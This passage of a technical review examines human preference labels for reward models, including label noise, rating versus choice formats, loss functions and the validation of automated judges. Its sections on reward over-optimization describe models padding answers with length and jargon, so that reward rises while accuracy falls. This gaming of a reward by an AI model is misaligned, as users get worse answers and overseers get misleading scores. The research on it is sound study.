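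Errors that are merely more common on some pairs can be less harmful. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated flipped labels concentrated on comparisons with a certain irrelevant feature. When the features followed a bell curve, these flips left the direction of the learned preferences unchanged, as random flips do. This may not hold for the lengths of real answers, which are often skewed by a few very long ones. In the same simulations, no method could undo flips on close calls.

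Errors that follow a pattern are also harder to find than uniform noise. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods for removing uniform noise often miss errors that depend on features of the items. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), errors in preference data typically depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

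### Scores from raters with different scales

A reward model trained on scores with a squared loss learns the average score for each kind of output. Suppose half the raters are lenient and add a point to every score, while the other half are strict and subtract one. If each answer goes to one random rater, an answer that is truly a point better than its rival will look a point worse in a quarter of pairs, when a strict rater scores it and a lenient one scores the rival. Over many similar pairs these offsets cancel, so they act like random errors.

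Differences between strict and lenient raters stop canceling out when the raters see different material. If the strict raters score most of the long answers, the reward model will learn to score long answers lower. If they score all the answers to medical prompts, every medical answer loses a point, but the order of the answers to each prompt stays the same. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change which model is best. Such a shift would still distort a data filter that keeps every answer above a fixed score.

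Raters who use more of the scale also have more influence on the average. Suppose three raters each give answer A a 4 and answer B a 5, while a fourth gives A a 7 and B a 1. A averages 4.75 and B averages 4.00, so A scores higher even though three of the four raters preferred B. That result is reasonable if the fourth rater noticed something serious, but not if that rater habitually uses extreme scores, and the average doesn't show which is the case.

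### How optimization amplifies errors

An error in a reward model that hardly matters on ordinary answers can become serious once a chatbot is trained to maximize the model's score. Suppose that adding x hundred words to a terse answer changes its true value by x − x²/4, so that detail helps at first and padding then does harm. Suppose also that the raters' bias toward length leads the reward model to add one extra point per hundred words.

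| Extra words | True value | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 0 | 4.00 |

Both columns rise until the answer has 200 extra words, so the reward model ranks every pair of answers in this range correctly and would get a perfect result on a test limited to these lengths. But training pushes the chatbot to 400 extra words, where the score is highest and the answer is no better than the terse one.

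Leo Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2023, using a fixed reward model in place of human annotators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the true reward in their experiments as rising with the square root of the trained model's divergence from the original, then falling. The same rise and fall appears in methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

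Two recent experiments show how far optimization can amplify a flaw in the reward, but neither compares response formats. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model as it trained against an imperfect reward. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 examples had dropped by 43 percentage points, and answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. In the medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score used for training, which came from rubrics rather than human labels, kept rising to 72%.

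Not every error grows in this way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still picks the best answer, however many it chooses from. The errors that matter are related to something the chatbot can change, such as length or tone. Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before.

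### Ratings and choices on the same responses

Developers had long trained reward models on either ratings or choices, but the two kinds of label came from different datasets, so nobody could tell whether differences in the results came from the format or the material. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia were the first to compare the two formats on matched data, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

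Annotators saw a prompt with two responses. They rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses. Three to five annotators judged most pairs.

The annotators' raw preferences agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments on each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these were far apart, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878 because this cleaning removed the disagreements, and 6,766 pairs remained for training.

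The preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences capture finer distinctions than a five-point scale.

That conclusion needs caution, because the cleaning can make random choices look like consistent preferences. Suppose annotators see no difference and, without a tie option, pick one response as "slightly better" at random. Three annotators will all pick the same one 25% of the time. At least three will match 62.5% of the time with four annotators, and always with five. Keeping only the three most similar judgments makes the preference look unanimous. Rounding the ratings also creates false ties, since averages of 2.67 and 3.33 both become 3. Some of the 45.5% surely reflects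 real differences, but the figure doesn't measure how much.

The order of the tasks also matters. The same annotators rated first and chose second, so they had just considered each response on five dimensions and may have wanted their choice to match their ratings. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, where different people scored and chose, the scores and choices matched far less often. The Nvidia data therefore show how well choices work after raters have scored both responses, and choices made without that preparation may work less well.

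### What the matched comparison found

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench's 2,985 tasks.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five dimensions | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Choices without strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
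| Helpfulness ratings, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

Plain choices did worst among these, but weighting them by preference strength almost closed the gap with ratings. If every task counted equally, the remaining 0.3 points would amount to about nine tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. The result is more striking because RewardBench tests models on choices, and Bansal and colleagues had found signs that models score better when evaluated in the format they were trained on.

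The best model was trained first on helpfulness ratings and then on choices, which suggests that each kind of label contains information the other lacks. Training on these labels raised its RewardBench score to 93.7. The last 0.4 points came from moving the model's parameters further in the direction the second round of training had moved them, by a factor chosen after trying nearly 30 values. At 94.1, the model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

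The two formats also produced different kinds of scores. Models trained on ratings mostly gave scores within the 0-to-4 range of the training data, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. The best combined model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and were meaningful only relative to its scores for other answers to the same prompt. Ratings are therefore more useful for discarding training examples that fall below a fixed standard.

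Written explanations were less useful for training. A model that learned to write a justification before naming the better response scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one that learned only to name it. The experiment used fewer than 7,000 pairs and free-form explanations, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from larger or more structured collections.

Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from choices without a separate reward model. Here the advantage of using strength almost disappeared. On Arena Hard, an automated test of chatbot answers, the chatbot scored 52.8 when training ignored strength, 52.6 when it used strength as a margin and 52.9 when it used strength as a weight. The margin of error was nearly three points.

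Nvidia's next dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, kept the graded choices. It has 36,299 training comparisons with a winner, more than five times as many as the previous dataset, according to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026). But 97% of the prompts have only one pair of responses, so the data rarely include a third response to compare.

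### Margin, weight or target

Reward model training can use preference strength in several ways. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is −ln σ(d), where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's and σ is the logistic function.

- A margin subtracts a number m from the gap, giving −ln σ(d − m). Meta introduced this for Llama 2.
- A weight multiplies the loss, giving −m × ln σ(d). Wang and colleagues introduced this version, which is like repeating strong preferences in the data.
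- A target replaces certainty with a probability p, giving −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d).

The table compares them for a pair with a current gap of 1. "Slightly better" has an m of 1 and a p of 75%, and "much better" has an m of 3 and a p of 95%.

| Use of strength | Loss for "slightly better" | Loss for "much better" | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | No limit |
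| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | No limit |
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.94 | No limit |
| Target | 0.56 | 0.36 | 1.10 for "slightly better", 2.94 for "much better" |

With margins and weights, a larger gap always lowers the loss, even for a slight preference. Only the target sets a gap beyond which the loss for a slight preference stops falling. But the target assumes that "slightly better" corresponds to a definite probability, which someone has to choose.

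Afsharrad and colleagues learn boundaries on the gap along with the scores, so they don't have to choose the numbers. If the boundaries were 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a gap of 1 would best fit "slightly better" and a gap of 4 would best fit "much better". They compared this method with the other three on both Nvidia datasets, starting from three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. These are the RewardBench averages.

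| Training data and starting model | Margin | Weight | Target | Learned boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

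Learned boundaries have the highest average, at 78.5, but score highest in only three of the six rows. The best method changes with the starting model, and the gaps are large. For Llama with HelpSteer2, the margin scores 4.5 points higher than the weight, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the weight did better with a larger Llama model and almost the same data. The tables also omit the ordinary loss, so we can't tell from them whether using strength helped in each case.

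Afsharrad and colleagues compared learned boundaries with the ordinary loss once, using Llama and HelpSteer2. With learned boundaries, the number of RewardBench errors fell from 433 to 282, and their average size, measured as how far the wrong answer's score was above the right one's, fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Smaller errors would be valuable because large ones could mislead a chatbot in training. But the method also penalizes large boundaries, which keeps all the scores within a narrow range, so the errors would have shrunk somewhat even if the model's confidence in its mistakes had not fallen.

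They also report that moving every label one level up or down barely affected accuracy. They call this a systematic shift, but each label moved in a random direction. The experiment therefore didn't test consistent errors, such as those from a rater who always overstates preferences or favors whichever response comes second.

The choice of benchmark can affect results as much as the choice of loss. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise choices to train a language model that writes its own criteria and then scores one answer at a time. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data scored higher on RewardBench (86.3 compared with 84.3) but lower on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers (70.3 compared with 78.7). It even scored slightly lower on RM-Bench than the language model it started from, so a high RewardBench score doesn't guarantee good judgments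 elsewhere.

### Finer labels and ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, explain why finer labels should help. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A. A binary label is 1 (for A) with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, so it averages the correct 0.8, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If annotators can also call a tie, recorded as 0.5, then 60% A labels and 40% ties give the same average with a variance of only 0.06. On a scale with a level at 0.8, every label could be exactly right. Finer labels can therefore contain less noise, so the reward model learns more from the same number of them.

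They tested this with simulated annotators. A strong reward model estimated the probability that one answer was better, and they drew labels from that probability at each level of detail. They then trained two small models, based on Llama and Gemma, and measured their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
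|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Nearly all the benefit of finer labels appeared on RewardBench, and most of it came from adding a tie option. Going from two levels to three raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, while going from three to five added less than one point.

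In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. On the same dataset, models trained with 25% to 75% ties did slightly better than those trained with none. RewardBench results varied without a clear pattern. With ties alone, accuracy fell to chance or below, since a model that gives every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. But accuracy remained good even with 75% ties, when only about 8,200 comparisons had a winner. This is evidence against the common practice of discarding ties.

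However, the simulated annotators fit the theory's assumption that changing the scale never changes the average judgment, which real people often violate. Among the experts who compared paintings, some never called a tie, while one did so a quarter of the time. If tie-prone annotators judge different material from the rest, their habits create systematic error. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. That would give the label a fixed meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own.

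### Whether strength predicts agreement

If preference strength is informative, strong preferences should be easier to reproduce. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3 by setting aside one annotator's judgment at a time and, when the other annotators all favored the same response, checking whether that annotator had too.

| Average strength among the other annotators (1 to 3) | Judgments set aside | Agreement |
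|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Perfect agreement in almost 4,000 judgments is suspicious, because chatbot users who repeated their own comparisons after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. Nvidia's data cleaning probably explains it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the three judgments on a pair could differ by at most two points on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. If HelpSteer3 used the same limit, its data could not include a case where two annotators averaged 2 or more in one direction and the third preferred the other response. The third could disagree only if both of the others had said "slightly better". The audit would then have measured mostly the effect of the filter, and only the unfiltered judgments could show whether annotators really agree this consistently.

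Khorasani and colleagues also trained chatbots with strength as a margin. Their full method also learns how much weight to give the gap on each prompt and divides each response's implicit reward by the response's length. They used 800 prompts to compare chatbots based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with one trained by ordinary DPO.

| Method | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Strength margin only | 54.8% |
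| Strength margin and length correction | 56.6% |
| Strength margin, length correction and prompt weights | 65.3% |
| SimPO, which corrects for length but ignores strength | 58.9% |

Most of the gain came from the prompt weights. The margin alone added less than five points with this model and made no noticeable difference with a smaller one (50.6%). SimPO did better without any strength labels, although the two methods differ in other ways. The prompt weights rely on strength labels, so this comparison doesn't show that the labels are useless, but collecting them just to add a fixed margin achieves little.

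A reward model judged all these comparisons, so some chatbots may have won partly because their answers had features that this particular model scored highly. The full method also beat DPO when GPT-4.1 was the judge, with a win rate of 21.6% against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, compared with 16.4% for DPO. Each method was trained with a single random seed, and no people compared the answers.

### Willingness to pay

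Whitfill and Slocum's theorem calls for labels that measure how much an improvement is worth, and they collected over 25,000 of them. Five labelers ranked pairs of responses and entered the most they would pay to get the better one. The dataset also includes answers from a variant in which they stated the value of each improvement relative to a reference improvement. On a small set that several people labeled, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time. Nobody timed them, but they thought naming an amount made each judgment take 6 to 10% longer.

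The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model they preferred overall. An algorithm that used the stated amounts favored the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and one that used only choices did so in 83.3%. The two algorithms favored different models in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the labeler had no overall preference in 12 of these, and that the algorithm using amounts agreed with the labeler in 32 of the other 36.

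This is good evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. However, the test favored stated amounts, because the same labelers also gave the overall preference and could reach it by adding up the numbers they had just put on three improvements. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one because its early results were promising, and selecting a version this way tends to exaggerate an effect.

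In a simulation, training on exact reward differences produced a 50% higher average reward than training on choices, and overtook it in a seventh as many steps. But the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results. The simulation shows what perfect cardinal labels could achieve, and people may be unable to supply labels nearly that accurate.

Whitfill and Slocum used the human labels to train two seven-billion-parameter chatbots, one on choices and the other on amounts, then checked how often each favored the response that people preferred.

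| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, training on amounts helped on important pairs and training on choices did better on style. But a coin flip would score 50% on the first line, so neither chatbot had learned much about which response people prefer. Both did worse than a coin flip on differences of substance. The two style figures could have come from as few as nine pairs. The results also depended heavily on one training setting. When it was lower, training on amounts scored 65% and training on choices scored 50%. When it was higher, both scored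 34%.

Whitfill and Slocum also report that training on amounts reduced the squared error in predicting held-out amounts by 56%. They argue that this couldn't happen if the amounts were only noise. But the test favors the model trained on amounts, because it measures how well each model predicts amounts. Since neither model picked the winner much more often than chance, part of the improvement may come from predicting smaller gaps rather than more accurate ones.

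The labelers also didn't have to pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found hypothetical and real payments broadly similar, but it studied goods people can buy. Labelers have little experience to draw on when deciding whether correcting a stranger's medical answer is worth $50. A stronger test would train larger models on amounts from many more labelers and have other people, who hadn't stated any amounts, decide which model they would rather use.

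## Audits and the validation of automated judges

Training mostly uses the differences between answers, but an auditor has to decide whether a whole system is acceptable. To do that, the auditor needs an absolute level (such as the share of harmful outputs), a limit to compare it with, and some idea of how uncertain the level is.

Pairwise choices can rank systems, but they don't measure how often each one fails. Suppose three chatbots give harmful answers to 30%, 20% and 12% of test prompts, and the limit is 10%. Raters who compare the answers will probably rank the third chatbot first, and enough comparisons will make that ranking very reliable, but it won't show that all three chatbots exceed the limit. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of automated graders for student mathematics, similarly associates pairwise ranking with collecting preferences, and scoring single outputs with work that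 needs calibrated absolute judgments.

Scores and yes-or-no labels do provide a level, but it depends on how raters treat outputs that could reasonably go either way.

### How borderline outputs change the verdict

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's outputs are clearly harmful, 15% are borderline and 80% are harmless. Raters find both "yes" and "no" reasonable for the borderline outputs, but the form asks "Is this harmful?" and accepts only one answer. If the raters give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt and answer "yes" for a fifth of the borderline outputs, the estimate is

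5% + 0.2 × 15% = 8%

If they err on the side of caution and answer "yes" for four-fifths of them, it is

5% + 0.8 × 15% = 17%

With a limit of 10%, the chatbot passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though its outputs and the raters' opinions of them are the same. Response sets would show that "yes" is a reasonable answer for 20% of outputs and the only reasonable answer for 5%, so the share of harmful outputs is between 5% and 20%, depending on what counts as harmful.

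Margins of error don't reveal this. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, the margin is 1.7 percentage points around the 8% and 2.3 points around the 17%, so two auditors could report results clearly on opposite sides of the limit.

Using more raters per output can make the labels look more settled while moving the estimates further apart. If each rater independently answers "yes" to a borderline output 20% of the time, the majority of five raters will do so only 5.8% of the time, and the estimate drops from 8% to 5.9%. If each answers "yes" 80% of the time, the estimate rises from 17% to 19.1%.

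How raters treat borderline outputs can even change which of two audited systems looks safer. If a second chatbot's outputs were 9% clearly harmful and 2% borderline, lenient raters would rate 9.4% of them harmful, worse than the first chatbot's 8%. Cautious raters would rate 10.6% harmful, much better than the first chatbot's 17%.

A range of 5% to 20% is enough to pass a system if the limit is 25%, or to fail it if the limit is 3%. If the limit falls within the range, someone has to decide how to count borderline outputs, and the people who set the limit are better placed to do that than individual raters guessing how the form is meant to be filled in. Response sets have their own weakness, because raters who tick both answers to avoid thinking will widen the range needlessly.

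### Separating opinions, mistakes and forced selection

Guerdan and colleagues break down a set of ratings into three components. The first is what raters would consistently accept after careful thought, which they call the stable response set. Genuine differences between raters belong here. The second is error, such as overlooking a reading of the text. The third is forced selection, which is how raters pick one option when they find several reasonable. In matrix form,

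forced choices = F × E × θ

where θ lists the share of raters with each stable response set, E contains the chances that mistakes turn one response set into another, and F contains the chances of picking each option from a given response set.

In an example with a single comment that may be toxic, the only mistake is that a tenth of the raters who should accept both answers overlook the toxic reading.

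| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Both reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| After careful thought | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| After mistakes | 20% | 35% | 45% |

If 20% of raters accept only "toxic" and 45% accept both answers, the forced-choice result depends on how the second group chooses. If they pick "toxic" 20% of the time, 20% + 0.2 × 45% = 29% of all raters answer "toxic". If they pick it 80% of the time, 56% do. In Civil Comments, a widely used dataset of online comments, a comment counts as toxic if at least half its ratings are "toxic", so this comment would be toxic only in the second case. With response sets, where raters select every answer they accept, 65% include "toxic" in both cases.

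The calculation can't be reversed using forced choices alone. A result of 29% would also arise if 29% of raters accepted only "toxic" and 71% accepted only "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same forced choices, so collecting more forced choices doesn't help. But asking some raters for both a forced choice and a response set makes it possible to estimate F.

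A simpler remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The three options then match the three possible response sets, so forced choice loses no information. The instruction is essential because raters would likely differ in how often they used an undefined "maybe", just as the experts who compared paintings used the tie option anywhere from never to a quarter of the time. Such variation also conflicts with the model's assumption that all raters have the same error rates and the same habits for picking between acceptable options.

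### How forced choice selects the wrong judge

Most auditors can't have people read every output, so they often use an automated judge after checking its labels against human labels on a small sample. For this check, they usually reduce several people's ratings to one "gold" label per output and count how often the judge agrees with it.

In the earlier chatbot example, 15% of outputs are borderline, and human raters usually answer "no" for these. Judge A detects the same ambiguity as the raters but answers "yes", while Judge B doesn't detect it.

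| | Clearly harmful (5%) | Borderline (15%) | Harmless (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, forced choice | Yes | No | No |
| Judge A, forced choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge B, forced choice | Yes | No | No |
| People, response set | Yes | Both | No |
| Judge A, response set | Yes | Both | No |
| Judge B, response set | Yes | No | No |

On forced choices, Judge B agrees with people on every output and Judge A on 85%, so the auditor picks B. If the policy is to block anything that could reasonably count as harmful, B will miss three-quarters of the outputs it should block, while Judge A, used with response sets, would miss none.

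Guerdan and colleagues measure the harm on two tasks. In content filtering, they count how often the judge and the human ratings lead to the same decision to allow or block an output. In prevalence estimation, they subtract the human estimate from the judge's. A judge can do well on one task and badly on the other. If it wrongly blocks 50 outputs and wrongly allows 50 others, its prevalence estimate matches the human estimate exactly, even though it has made 100 wrong decisions.

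*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 11 rating tasks and found that the usual validation picked a judge up to 31% worse than the one response sets would have picked. The paper's first version, which tested five commercial language models on a toxicity dataset, put the gap at 34%.

In an intermediate version of the paper, the researchers gave eight models both forced-choice and response-set instructions and sampled ten answers per item. The models differed widely in how they resolved ambiguity. When they judged the fluency of summaries, the chance that a model that had picked the negative answer would also accept the positive one ranged from 10% to 53%.

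The existing human data contained only forced choices, so nobody knew which response sets people would have given. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of assumptions about these sets, based on how the models behaved. The worst gaps show what can go wrong under those assumptions, but it is still unknown how often this happens with real raters.

Some validations selected a poor judge even under the assumption that people's forced choices reflected every answer they considered acceptable. For fluency, one standard agreement measure favored GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimates. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries, because the models' forced choices didn't match the answers they accepted.

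The fix needs fairly little extra data. When the researchers estimated F from just 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings, they selected judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If only forced choices are available, they recommend comparing the full distribution of human answers with the judge's distribution instead of comparing majority labels, which hide splits among raters. One measure of this kind did nearly as well as response sets until about 20 to 30% of negative answers came from raters who would also have accepted a positive one. The method applies only to discrete options, not continuous scores, and response sets may demand more thought from raters.

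### Human labels as the yardstick

When an auditor validates an automated judge against human labels, any error that the response format introduced into those labels becomes part of the standard, so a judge that makes the same error appears more accurate than one that avoids it. The auditor may then run the chosen judge on millions of outputs without further human checks.

Statistical corrections don't solve this. In prediction-powered inference, an auditor labels a large set of outputs with a judge and uses a small set of human labels to correct its bias. Suppose a judge marks 12% of 100,000 outputs as harmful. On a random 1,000 of them it also marks 12%, while people mark 8%. The corrected estimate is

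12% + (8% − 12%) = 8%

If the same people had decided borderline cases more cautiously and marked 17%, the corrected estimate would be 17%. The correction removes the difference between the judge and the human labels but leaves any errors in the human labels.

The choice of agreement statistic can also favor one format over another. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs they order the same way, subtracting the number they order oppositely, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C and a judge that can only accept or reject accepts A and B. It gets two of the three pairs right and ties the third, for a tau of 2/3. A common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties and gives 0.82. But the judge doesn't distinguish A from B, so someone using it to find the best answer would have to choose between them at random and would pick A only half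 the time.

Gondara and colleagues found that, with real judges, the ranking of response formats depended on whether they used tau-b or plain tau. Accept-or-reject ranked first of five formats for two of their three judges under tau-b, but last for two of the three under plain tau. With one judge, the top-rated response was also among those GPT-4 rated highest in 51% of cases with accept-or-reject labels, 58% with a scale from 1 to 5 and 61% with a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 36% expected from random selection. GPT-4's ratings are themselves only a stand-in for quality.

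### How automated judges respond to the format

Automated judges also give inconsistent numerical ratings. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 language models score each response in a pair separately, ten times, with the usual randomness in their output. Even the most consistent models gave their most frequent score only 70 to 80% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found that scores varied between runs.

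The scores also bunched near the top of the 1-to-10 scale. Some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 to the responses that GPT-4 had rejected, so an auditor who treats 7 as acceptable would learn very little from those judges' scores.

A longer scale reduced ties but introduced some mistakes. With a scale from 1 to 5, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored GPT-4's preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, lower in 7.4% and the same in 42.5%. With a scale from 1 to 10, the figures were 61.2%, 11.7% and 27.1%. Of the pairs that the finer scale no longer tied, the model scored GPT-4's preferred response higher in a little under three-quarters. People and language models may not benefit from the same scale, though. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that the two agreed most closely on a scale from 0 to 5.

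Developers can get finer scores from a language model judge without changing the scale by averaging the scores it might give, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it puts 60% on 8 and 40% on 9, the average is 8.4. In effect, this turns a point rating into a distributional response. Girrbach and colleagues found that such averages matched or beat ordinary scores, improving accuracy on pairs by up to five percentage points. The judge's probabilities can still be inaccurate, and one of the models they tested needed a different method because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

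Asking a judge to compare two responses directly, instead of scoring them, removes most ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge on 7,000 pairs of responses. Scores from 0 to 100 tied in 59.8% of pairs, while direct comparisons tied in 3.9%. When the scores tied but one response was better according to the study's reference, the direct comparison picked the better response 78.5% of the time. The judge had evidently detected differences that its scores did not reflect.

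Comparisons introduce position bias instead. Gondara and colleagues measured it by showing the same pair in both orders. On a scale where +2 means that the first response is much better and −2 that the second is, the verdicts are

original order: q + b

reversed order: −q + b

where q is the preference for a particular response and b is the preference for whichever comes first. Adding the two verdicts and halving the sum gives b. DeepSeek and Qwen models leaned toward the second response, with a b of −0.33, and Nvidia's Nemotron leaned toward the first, with a b of 0.89. If Nemotron truly preferred a response by 0.5, it would give a verdict of 1.39 when that response came first and 0.39 when it came second, so the response in first place would win both times. Averaging over both orders removes the bias.

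Response order can have a large effect on an automated judge's choice. When each judge compared four responses in a fixed order, Nemotron picked the first one in 67.5% of cases and DeepSeek picked the last one in 44.6%. Without a position effect, each position would win about 25% of the time. When Nemotron compared a response with itself, it declared a tie in only 42.3% of cases.

These differences mattered less after training. Gondara and colleagues used one judge's labels to select training data and trained 66 small models. Training on selected data beat training on random data, but no format was detectably better than another. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than three to five points in win rate, so smaller effects may exist. An auditor uses the judge's labels directly as the result, so no training step reduces the differences between formats.

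### Strict and lenient judges

Audits with a cutoff are especially sensitive to how strict a judge is. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a model from educational testing in which a judge forms a continuous impression and then reports the band it falls into. The chance of a score of at least k is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

where θ is the quality of the answer, β is the quality at which the judge becomes willing to give k, and α measures how clearly it separates good answers from bad ones. Each wording of the judge's instructions can have its own α and β.

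Suppose an answer is 0.3 standard deviations better than average, α is 2 and the cutoff is a score of 4. If β is 0, the answer reaches the cutoff 65% of the time. If a slightly different instruction raises β to 0.5, the rate drops to 40%. Across many answers of varying quality, the pass rate would fall from 50% to about 35%. The ranking of the answers would hardly change, so an auditor who checked only correlations wouldn't notice the drop.

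Current judges differ in how severely they score failures. Apollo Research (2026) inserted failures into AI coding sessions and had models score 2,904 of the resulting records for severity. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high severity scores, while Claude Sonnet and Opus gave more conservative ones. Apollo Research points out that this matters when scores determine which failures trigger an alert or a human review. The same cutoff would send more cases to reviewers with one judge than with another.

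Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal whether a judge is consistently too lenient. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports an experiment in which two small judges each scored 300 answers three times, from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, but its scores averaged 23 points higher than those of nine human raters and correlated with them at only 0.28. Qwen gave identical scores for 92.3% of answers, but averaged 9.5 points higher than the human raters, with a correlation of 0.34. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97, which is extraordinarily high for independent ratings, and the answers came from a very weak model. Stronger judges and more typical answers could give quite different figures.

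### Expert estimates of AI risk

Some risks are too rare or too new to count in a sample of outputs, so researchers ask experts to estimate them. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts how likely a cybercrime group would be to create working malware with a language model's help. They told the experts that the probability was 25% without such help. For each of five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts then estimated the probability if that task were the hardest the model could solve.

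The study followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). For each task, the experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and giving a first estimate, five minutes discussing it in one of two groups, and two and a half minutes revising it. They didn't have to agree. Seven people answered every question, and Murray and colleagues excluded two participants for misunderstanding it and averaged the others' estimates.

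The averages ranged from 30–35% for the models of the time to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. These are the individual estimates for the second-hardest task.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |
| Gap between group averages | 18 points | 25 points |

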